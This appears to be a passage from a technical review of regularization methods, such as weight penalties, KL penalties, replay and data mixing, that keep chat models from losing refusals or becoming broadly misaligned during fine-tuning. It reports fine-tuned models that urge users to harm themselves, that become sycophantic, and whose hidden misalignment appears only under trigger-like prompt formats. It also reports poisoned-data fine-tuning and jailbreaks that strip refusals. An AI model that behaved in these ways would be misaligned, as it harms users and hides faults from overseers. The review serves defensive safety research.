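A few safety examples can restore refusals after fine-tuning, but developers usually prefer not to lose them at all. Most methods for preventing this loss keep either the weights or the outputs close to those of an earlier version of the model, called the anchor. For a chat model, the choice of anchor matters as much as the choice of distance measure.

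### Pretrained or safety-trained anchor

L2-SP pulled image classifiers toward their pretrained weights to preserve useful features learned in pretraining. But developers train most refusals into a chat model after pretraining, so its pretrained weights encode few of them.

The one-weight formula for L2-SP shows how a pull toward the pretrained weights could remove refusals even when the new data gives no reason to. Suppose the refusal score is a single weight, which safety training raised from −1 to 5. The new task barely depends on this weight, so the curvature h is 0.1, and the best value for the task is still 5. With α = 1 and the safety-trained model as anchor, the weight stays at 5 and the model refuses 99.3% of the time. With the pretrained model as anchor, the weight eventually settles at −0.45 and the model refuses 39% of the time.

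When a penalty acts on outputs, the choice of anchor model matters mainly at the start of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) defines shallow alignment partly by how closely the safety-trained and pretrained models agree on later tokens. If they agree, a KL penalty toward either model has much the same effect on those tokens. At the start, where the models differ, a penalty toward the pretrained model would often favor compliance over refusal.

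Papers don't always make the anchor obvious. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, describe their method as preserving "pretrained" safety, but their anchor is a finished chat model. With LoRA, the anchor can also depend on how the developer stores the safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, trained one LoRA update for safety, merged it into the weights, and then trained a second one for the customer's task. Shrinking the second update toward zero moves the model back toward the safety-trained model. If they had kept training the first update instead, shrinking it would have moved the model back toward the pretrained model.

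### Holding the weights in place

Lisa alternates between safety examples and the customer's data, by default for 100 and 900 steps. In each phase it adds a proximal term to the loss:

(ρ/2)‖w − w_last‖²

where w_last is the weight vector at the end of the previous phase. This is L2-SP with an anchor that moves. Huang and colleagues tested it on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights that learned to classify movie reviews, and also tested each part of the method alone. A moderation model judged the answers to malicious instructions.

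| Method | Harmful answers, clean data | Harmful answers, 10% harmful data | Accuracy, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| Alternating only | 34.3% | 49.0% | 95.2% |
| Proximal term only | 31.4% | 32.3% | 87.3% |
| Both (Lisa) | 34.9% | 40.2% | 94.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 38.3% | 41.8% | 11.6% |

The proximal term alone, the closest of these methods to L2-SP, protected refusals best but lowered accuracy by about eight points. On school math problems, it prevented the model from learning. Accuracy was 4.2%, compared with 4.3% for a model trained only on safety examples and 22.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. With safety examples mixed in, a stronger penalty reduced accuracy much less. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 10 cut harmful answers from 47.4% to 36.3%, while accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 94.5%.

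These results are evidence about fine-tuning on poisoned data more than about ordinary fine-tuning. A model trained only on the safety examples already gave harmful answers about 34% of the time. Fine-tuning on clean movie reviews barely changed that rate, so there was almost no increase for Lisa to prevent.

Huang and colleagues plotted weight distance and found it was smaller with a larger ρ, but they measured it from the weights at the last switch between phases. Training lasted about 20 rounds, and small moves in each round can add up to a large distance from the safety-trained model.

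### Restricting the direction of the move

Other methods allow large moves as long as they go in directions judged safe. Safe LoRA and AsFT both take these directions from the difference between the safety-trained and pretrained weights. Safe LoRA projects LoRA updates onto them, while AsFT adds a penalty that steers updates along them. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared both with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, and the results varied widely. When a Qwen 2.5 model was fine-tuned on math, Safe LoRA cut harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 94.5% to 44.5%. When the same model was fine-tuned to classify movie reviews or news, the rate was 95% with or without Safe LoRA. AsFT kept the rate to 7% for a small Llama model, but an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 gave more harmful answers with AsFT (95%) than without it (87%).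 One might expect this if, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, safety has no linear subspace of its own.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, instead describe the weights in different coordinates. Suppose a unit computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, and its two inputs are always equal on dangerous requests. Refusals then depend only on the sum w1 + w2. If we freeze only w1, training can still change the sum by changing w2. If we describe the weights by their sum and difference, we can freeze the sum and let training change the difference.

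Their method, WSR-Tune, finds such coordinates for each layer by running the model on safety examples. It collects the layer's inputs, computes the eigenvectors U of their covariance matrix, and rewrites the weights W as

W̃ = WU

WSR-Tune then freezes the 10% of W̃'s entries with the largest gradients on the safety examples and fine-tunes the rest. U only rotates the coordinates, so it preserves L2 distances. WSR-Tune therefore restricts the directions in which the weights can move but does not penalize how far they move. The main results include no weight distances.

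The next table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on math problems. The attacks include plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). An attack counts as successful if the answer doesn't begin with a typical refusal phrase.

| Method | Successful attacks | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Lisa | 10.0% | 14.4% |
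| AsFT | 5.3% | 19.7% |
| Freezing important weights, original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing. The new coordinates lowered the attack rate by another 2.3 points, but also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. They helped more in another experiment, on a Llama 2 model with extra safety training. With a tenth of the entries frozen, the attack rate was 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones.

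The frozen entries may not explain this advantage, because freezing 1% of entries worked as well as freezing 10%. The AdamW optimizer scales each coordinate's step separately, so rotating the coordinates changes training even if nothing is frozen. The ablation has no run with the rotation alone. The gains were also smaller on newer models, with the attack rate falling from 9.3% to 5.6% on Llama 3.1 and from 3.6% to 2.7% on Qwen 2.5.

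### KL-regularized fine-tuning

Elcock and colleagues ran the broadest test of an output penalty. They trained four Qwen and Llama chat models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on mathematics or programming problems and measured 15 aspects of behavior. These included refusal, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and stated willingness to accept shutdown.

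Ordinary SFT shifted these measures by an average of 5.0 percentage points, with individual shifts from −26.0 to +18.4. Improvements were about as common as declines. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a weak KL penalty of 0.005, shifted the measures by 1.5 points.

The researchers then added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models, each with 3 billion weights:

SFT loss + β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

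They computed the KL over the whole vocabulary at every position in the training examples. The table covers 112 detailed measures across the two models and two tasks. A measure counts as unchanged only if a statistical test showed it moved by less than 5 points.

| β | Average shift (points) | Changed | Unchanged | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
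| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

A weak penalty (β = 0.05) did very little, and one more measure changed than with no penalty. The average shift halved only at β = 0.5. These figures combine refusals with all the other measures, and each setting was run only once.

Elcock and colleagues also looked for drift inside the models by measuring the distance between a model's average internal states for two contrasting sets of prompts, then dividing it by the same distance in the starting model. A ratio below 1 means fine-tuning moved the two averages closer together. For refusal, the ratio in the Qwen model trained on mathematics was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at the higher β settings. Across checkpoints, changes in this distance correlated at 0.81 with changes in refusal behavior, with a reported interval of 0.54 to 0.92. The true uncertainty is probably wider because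 checkpoints from one run resemble each other.

Behavior and internal states could also move in opposite directions. Sycophancy got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while the internal states kept moving away from those of the starting model. A score that returns to its old value is therefore weak evidence that the internal states have returned too. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) penalizes this kind of internal change by adding the squared movement of the internal states along a "safety direction" to the loss. It does not penalize perpendicular movement.

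The study doesn't report mathematics or programming scores for each β, so the penalty's effect on them is unknown. It doesn't report weight distances either, so the reinforcement learning models may have preserved more simply because their weights moved less. On mathematics, the reinforcement learning runs took 150 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, while SFT took 351 steps at a rate that peaked at 0.00002 and averaged about half that. If a weight typically moves by no more than the learning rate at each step, it could move at most 0.00075 in the reinforcement learning runs and 0.0035 in SFT.

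### Adding replay of pretraining-like data

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) did measure the drawbacks of the same kind of KL penalty in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, but they tested general abilities, not refusals. They used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 examples of tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines.

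In some runs the researchers also mixed in replay data. Developers of open models rarely publish their pretraining data, so the researchers used a public collection of web pages instead and trained the model to predict the next token. Forgetting is the average drop on six general benchmarks. The gain is the improvement on the new task, measured by how similar the model's answers were to reference answers. The models began near 81 on this similarity scale.

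| β | Forgetting, no replay | Gain, no replay | Forgetting, equal replay | Gain, equal replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

"Equal replay" means one web example for each training example. With three web examples per training example and β = 0.001, forgetting fell to 2.0 and the gain was still 2.7. Combining a very weak penalty with replay removed most of the forgetting without reducing the gain on the new task, but stopping forgetting completely removed a substantial part of that gain.

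These values of β don't carry over to other studies. At β = 0.1, Riemer and colleagues' models learned little and forgot nothing, but Elcock and colleagues' models still showed most of the drift they had without a penalty. The two studies differ in their tasks, learning rates and use of LoRA, and perhaps in how they average the loss over tokens.

Replay also anchors the model, in this case to web text that resembles its pretraining data. This should help preserve general knowledge, but web text rarely shows an assistant refusing a request. Any protection for refusals would therefore have to come mostly from the KL term, which compares the model with the finished chat model. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how well such methods preserve safety than to how well they preserve task skills.

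### Penalizing only some tokens

A KL penalty on every token also resists the changes that the new task requires. Refusals depend heavily on how an answer begins, so Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 to constrain the first few tokens most strongly. PACT, a method by Wang and colleagues, selects tokens by identity instead of by position. It runs a safety-trained model and its pretrained version on harmful requests and finds the 50 tokens whose probability safety training raised most, such as "I", "cannot" and "Such". During fine-tuning, it adds a forward KL penalty on only these tokens, multiplied by 3, with more weight on those whose probability rose most.

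The comparison below is for a Qwen 2.5 model fine-tuned to classify news, using data that was 10% harmful. Each row below "KL on all tokens" adds one component to the row above it.

| Method | Accuracy | Harmful answers (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.2% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Constraint strongest on first tokens | 89.3% | 45.5% |
| KL on all tokens | 89.3% | 73.0% |
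| KL on 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| with importance weights | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| with a reference that ignores the request | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| with that reference fading later in the answer (PACT) | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Restricting the KL to safety tokens lowered the harmful rate by only four points. The largest improvement came from changing the reference predictions. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference model predicts each token after reading the harmful text before it. A model whose refusals are shallow then predicts more harmful text, so the penalty does little to keep the fine-tuned model from learning the example. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the reference model makes when it sees the answer so far but not the request.

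Because of its importance weights, PACT's target differs from the starting model. If the safety-trained model gives two safety tokens equal probability and one has twice the weight of the other, PACT's target is two-thirds and one-third. The starting model therefore has a penalty of 0.057 nats before any fine-tuning, and training pushes it toward the more heavily weighted token. This may help explain why Llama 3.1 gave fewer harmful answers after PACT (0%) than before fine-tuning (9.5%). The model may also have begun to refuse more harmless requests, which the safety tests could not detect because they used only harmful ones.

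On clean news data, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful rate only from 7% to 8%. PACT lowered it to 6%, but accuracy was 88.6% instead of 90.9%.

Bach and Tran provide better evidence about harmless data. They penalize changes in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, for one or a few refusal words:

λ Σ (starting logit − tuned logit)²

Constraining only the word "I" while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with rank-16 LoRA cut harmful answers from 23.7% to 2.9%. The loss on held-out Alpaca examples was 0.80, compared with 0.79 for ordinary LoRA.

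Keeping a word's logit constant doesn't keep its probability constant, however. If "I" has a logit of 5 and the logit of the only other possible word rises from 0 to 10, the probability of "I" falls from 99.3% to 0.7% without any penalty. Bach and Tran also found that constraining randomly chosen tokens made the model safer, so the method may work mostly by limiting changes to the outputs in general. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues report how far the weights moved.

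### Weight and output penalties in the same experiment

No published experiment appears to run L2-SP and a KL penalty side by side on refusals. The closest is by Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*. They trained a pretrained Llama 2 model on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on math problems, movie reviews or code. They compared several methods from research on forgetting:

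- **Elastic weight consolidation** applies its Fisher-weighted penalty to the distance from the safety-trained weights.
- **Learning without forgetting** penalizes the squared change in the model's last internal state on the customer's data.
- **Dark experience replay** penalizes the squared change in logits on a few hundred stored safety examples.
- **A-GEM** computes the gradient g_safe of the loss on stored safety examples. If the task gradient g conflicts with it (g·g_safe < 0), the method replaces g with g − (g·g_safe/‖g_safe‖²) g_safe.

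| Method | Harmful answers after math | Math accuracy | Harmful answers after code | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |

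Dark experience replay and A-GEM, which constrain what the model computes, did much better than elastic weight consolidation, which constrains its weights. But elastic weight consolidation is very sensitive to its settings. It reached 92.2% accuracy on movie reviews in this study, while in Huang and colleagues' study it fell to 45.2% even on clean data. The result is therefore evidence against only one configuration of one weight penalty. Dark experience replay and A-GEM also use refusal examples throughout training, an advantage unrelated to the choice of distance.

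Learning without forgetting is the fairer comparison, since it doesn't replay refusals either. However, its harmful rates on all three tasks are identical, to a tenth of a point, in the experiments with clean data and with 10% harmful data, so one set of figures may be a copying error. The method computes its penalty on the customer's data, so the penalty depends on what the customer uploads. In a further test on math, its harmful rate rose to 55.6% when harmful examples made up 20% of the data, compared with 3.5% for dark experience replay.

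Storing refusals avoids this dependence, and few are needed. With 10% harmful data, dark experience replay held harmful answers to 3.5% with 50 stored examples and 2.3% with 250. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise computes a KL penalty toward the safety-trained model on separate safety data. But replaying refusals can make a model refuse too often. After training on math with 10% harmful data, the model with dark experience replay refused 14.4% of requests that only looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for learning without forgetting and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

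## Penalties against broad misalignment from narrow training data

In emergent misalignment, a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions, whereas a model that loses its refusals complies with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The tuned model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The insecure code can't be the whole cause, because most of the misalignment disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*,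 calls this the control that defines the phenomenon.

### Five interventions during training

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for interventions that a company selling fine-tuning could apply to its customers' training runs. They tuned Qwen 2.5 chat models with rank-32 LoRA, making one pass over 5,400 flawed answers from one domain: insecure code, or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They compared five interventions:

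- **KL penalty:** adds λ times the KL divergence between the tuned and starting models to the loss, computed on the flawed training examples themselves.
- **LDIFS:** penalizes the squared L2 distance between the two models' internal activations on the same examples, at every fifth layer.
- **Persona vectors:** add an "evil" direction to the activations during training only, so that the weights have less reason to learn it.
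- **Inoculation prompting:** tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, then drops that instruction afterwards.
- **Data mixing:** adds harmless chat examples, here 5% as many as there are flawed ones.

The researchers then asked each model 24 general questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The researchers also asked new questions from the training domain. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions, followed by the percentage within the training domain. All results are for the model with 7 billion weights.

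| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty (λ = 0.1) | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| LDIFS (λ = 1) | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Persona vectors | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 / 53.2 | 16.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 52.5 | 17.9 / 14.7 |
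| Random safe data | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
| Selected safe data | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed 90% to 92% of the misaligned answers to general questions in every domain, even though it was computed only on the training data. On the 32-billion-weight model, it cut the rate of misaligned answers after medical training from 35.4% to 2.5%. This protection may not last, however. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others in which broad misalignment returned after a little more training without the penalty.

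Each score comes from a single run. The paper lists the KL result for legal advice twice at the same setting, once as 2.2% and once as 3.0%. That difference can't explain a fall from 25%, but it could reverse the ranking of the better methods. Domingues and colleagues warn that rates measured this way also depend on the small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds. When Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of the answers with GPT-4o, the scores shifted but the ranking of methods stayed about the same.

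### Why the LDIFS result says little about distance

LDIFS left general misalignment nearly unchanged. LDIFS penalizes changes in activations, while L2-SP penalizes changes in weights. Either kind of change can be large while the other is small, so this result isn't evidence about L2-SP.

The LDIFS result isn't strong evidence against activation penalties either. The main comparison used only λ = 1, but the researchers had also tried 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 and found almost no difference. Narrow misalignment rates barely changed at any strength, and LDIFS had little effect on harmless tasks. A penalty strong enough to constrain training should interfere with something, so this one was probably too weak at every strength tested.

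*BLOCK-EM* (2026) applies a similar penalty to selected internal features linked to misalignment, but only when they change in the harmful direction. The penalty suppressed emergent misalignment during one pass over the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other directions in the same layer.

### What the KL penalty costs

Kaczér and colleagues count a high narrow rate as a success. They treat the flawed answers as a stand-in for any unusual task that a customer might want the model to learn. The KL penalty roughly halved the narrow rate for code and cut it by more than 60% for legal and security advice. A weaker penalty cost less, but how much protection remained depended on the data:

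| λ | Code: general / narrow | Medical: general / narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 / 51.6 | 19.8 / 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 / 52.5 | 15.4 / 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 / 50.2 | 10.3 / 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 / 7.5 | 0 / 6.6 |

At λ = 0.03, the penalty removed most of the general misalignment from the code run with almost no loss of the narrow skill. The same strength removed only about half of it from the medical run.

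The KL penalty's drawback was clearer on a harmless task. The researchers made up arithmetic problems in which the operators trade meanings. If + and × are swapped, for example, 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0% or 1%, the same as before training. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the penalized model reached 48%, compared with 37% for ordinary fine-tuning.

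The complete failure is surprising for a penalty of 0.1. Suppose the starting model is almost certain of the usual answer, and the training data always gives the swapped one. With forward KL, the loss is lowest when the tuned model's prediction is a weighted average of the training answer, with weight 1, and the starting model's prediction, with weight λ. At λ = 0.1, the swapped answer should therefore get 1/1.1, or 91%, of the probability. Reverse KL is stricter, but even if the starting model gave the swapped answer a one-in-a-million chance, the optimum would give it 69%.

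The penalty may have been stronger than it looks. If the code summed the KL over a 20-token answer but averaged the task loss, the effective λ would be 2, and the usual answer would keep two-thirds of the probability. Training might also have ended before the model reached the optimum. Either way, the researchers tested the swapped operators at only one penalty strength, so the result doesn't show that every useful KL penalty would block such a task.

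The KL penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty. The answers are passages copied from the text, so the model may mainly have needed to learn what form an answer should take. The task with swapped operators instead requires answers to which the model previously assigned very low probability.

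In reinforcement learning on school math problems, a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with β = 0.1. With β = 1, accuracy after training was 61.3%, lower than before training. With persona vectors at the strength used in the main comparison, it fell to 38.3%.

### Mixing in selected data

Kaczér and colleagues concluded that mixing in selected safe data worked best overall. It removed an average of 94% of general misalignment in the smaller model, left the narrow skill intact, and did not interfere with the swapped operators or the math.

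To choose the data, they took models already misaligned by training on the other domains and compared their loss on each candidate example with the aligned model's loss:

score = (misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / aligned model's loss

A small constant in the denominator keeps very low losses from dominating. High-scoring examples are ones that a misaligned model predicts badly, so training on them counteracts misalignment. Many of the top examples were refusals. Training on these made the models' answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

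Unlike a KL penalty on the customer's data, safe examples let the model change its answers in the customer's domain, as long as it still answers ordinary requests well. This is why mixing preserved the narrow skill, which is a large part of why it was judged best. The KL penalty did better on other criteria, including coherence. With selected data, 11% to 15% of the smaller model's general answers were incoherent, compared with at most 2.3% with the KL penalty.

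The case for selected data is also weaker in the larger model:

| Method, 32 billion weights | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.2% | 40.8% | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| KL penalty | 0% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 5% random safe data | 0.8% | 3.2% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| 5% selected safe data | 0.3% | 4.0% | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| 20% selected safe data | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
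| 50% selected safe data | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With 5% added data, selection helped in only two domains, and the KL penalty gave lower misalignment than selected data in three domains. With 20% added data, selected data did better than the KL penalty in every domain except code, but training on the extra examples takes correspondingly more compute.

Mixing may also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. The rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3% when the same questions included an instruction to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

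The effect isn't limited to code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a prompt said the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties, so it's unclear whether they hide misalignment in the same way.

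Mixing a model's reports about itself into its fine-tuning data can prevent more emergent misalignment than mixing in ordinary instructions. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found this with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, another kind of data that causes emergent misalignment.

### KL on a few hundred alignment examples

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization* (2025), applied the KL penalty to different inputs. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and computed the KL on about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The penalty therefore didn't directly oppose learning the medical task. They compared it with several other ways to use the same examples:

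- mixing them into the training data, with or without extra weight;
- penalizing changes in the model's internal representations of them;
- removing the part of each task gradient that points along the gradient on these examples;
- DPO, with aligned answers preferred to misaligned ones.

They also tried Safe LoRA, which doesn't use these examples.

Every method traded medical-task performance against general alignment. KL and DPO gave the best trade-offs, and Safe LoRA did worse than the others. Mixing in the examples without extra weight slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but hurt performance on the medical task.

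This seems to contradict Kaczér and colleagues' study, where mixing worked. The amount of data can't explain the difference, since Kaczér and colleagues' 5% of 5,400 is 270 examples, about as many as Azarbal and colleagues used. Variety might explain it, because Kaczér and colleagues drew from a broad collection of harmless requests, and Azarbal and colleagues found that mixing worked better with more diverse safety examples. The two studies also defined success differently. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer scoring below 80 as misaligned, since the starting model never scored lower, while Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30.

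One commenter on their post was surprised that KL did so much better than mixing. As the mixture formula above implies, forward KL on a prompt amounts to training on the starting model's own predictions. If the starting model had written the 300 answers, mixing them in with enough weight would serve much the same purpose. But KL uses the probabilities of all possible tokens, while mixing uses only the token that appears in the answer. A model can memorize 300 fixed answers without preserving the behavior behind them, and Azarbal and colleagues saw such overfitting. Benjamin and colleagues had suspected that training on stored labels leads to the same problem.

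The source of the added answers seems to matter less for misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues also mixed in answers from the starting model. With 5% added data, general misalignment was about the same as with answers from other sources. The exception was code training in the larger model, where misalignment fell from 0.8% to 0%. The larger model also responded much more coherently.

### Which examples protect which behavior

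Azarbal and colleagues' second experiment shows how much the choice of examples matters. They taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some training problems, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model became better at arithmetic, but it also began to confirm users' wrong answers, even on problems it could solve. This sycophancy spread to other mathematics and to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

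The researchers used alignment data in which the assistant corrects false claims about capital cities. With this data, removing conflicting gradients gave the best trade-off, and the KL and representation penalties looked promising. The representation penalty resembles LDIFS, so activation distance can apparently be useful on suitable inputs. Results varied widely across six training runs, though. The training data directly encouraged sycophancy about greatest common divisors, and only alignment examples on that topic prevented it there.

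A toy task isolates this dependence. Gemma learned to name a color given a point and a trigger word from a category such as animals, foods or emotions. The researchers then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions only. The model learned the change, but its accuracy on all other categories dropped to zero.

Mixing in 20 data points for a single word from another category restored accuracy on that word but usually not on other words from its category. Mixing in five words from one category often restored accuracy on other categories too. Words for negative emotions were the hardest to protect, probably because they are closest in meaning to the words that changed. Random strings were the furthest in meaning, and a single example recovered much of the lost accuracy on other strings. These tests mixed in data instead of using a KL penalty, but the effect of a KL penalty also depends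 on the inputs used to compute it.

This pattern is awkward for developers because protecting the behavior most at risk may require examples very similar to it, and emergent misalignment shows up on questions they didn't expect the training to affect.

### Penalties on the weights

L2-SP may do badly against emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues describe a finding by Soligo and others that a model can fit flawed data with a smaller weight change by becoming broadly misaligned than by becoming misaligned in only one domain. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, L2-SP would then favor the broadly misaligned one, much as it favored the dangerous direction in the two-weight model. A strong enough penalty would prevent both kinds of misalignment, but it would also prevent the model from learning from the data.

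Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested L2-SP in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on insecure code and sampled 800 answers to general questions at each penalty strength.

| λ | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
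| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0% | 99% |

The test can't show whether L2-SP prevents emergent misalignment, because almost none occurred. It was designed to check whether a smaller update would cause misalignment by leaving too little room to learn the narrow skill alone. The number of misaligned answers rose from one to nine, but the researchers treat all four misalignment rates as background noise. More of the answers were also coherent, so more could count as misaligned. Each setting was run only once. The test showed more clearly that even the weakest penalty removed most of the narrow skill.

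In the same study, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of general answers misaligned. That model would have been a better test of L2-SP, but the researchers did not repeat the run with the penalty. No published experiment appears to have applied L2-SP to a model with substantial emergent misalignment.

Their LoRA results are evidence against a simple link between distance and misalignment. On insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1, the most restricted update, to 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.3%, even though it moved the model's internal activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains. The pattern isn't general, since it didn't appear in the versions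 with 7 and 14 billion weights, and other researchers have misaligned GPT-4o by fully fine-tuning it on insecure code.

Nadaf compared constraints on activations and weights more directly, in a 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model trained on bad advice. Nadaf ran the starting model on identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the main differences between its internal states as directions related to the persona. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was trained to give.

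Preventing the weights from updating along the same directions barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the constraint and 26.7% without it. The model still learned most of the narrow task. The constraint may have blocked the wrong weight changes. Nadaf found that these directions, once translated into weights, overlap with the direction of misalignment about as much as random ones do. A constraint based on the updates of models that had already become misaligned reduced the rate slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%, but made the model much less able to portray a bad character on request.

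Restricting a direction can even increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-weight model away from the misaligned persona during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs. They think training overcompensated for the steering. Kaczér and colleagues instead used persona vectors to push the activations toward the persona, which reduced misalignment.

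Less training may be a better way to limit movement than any of these penalties. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models learned their target task before they became misaligned. Stopping early usually avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. For closed models, where customers can't save intermediate versions, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned consistently, so the early-stopping result may depend on the model. Kaczér and colleagues did not compare their penalties with early stopping, although Gao and colleagues had made that comparison for reward models.

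## Regularization and hidden traits in training data

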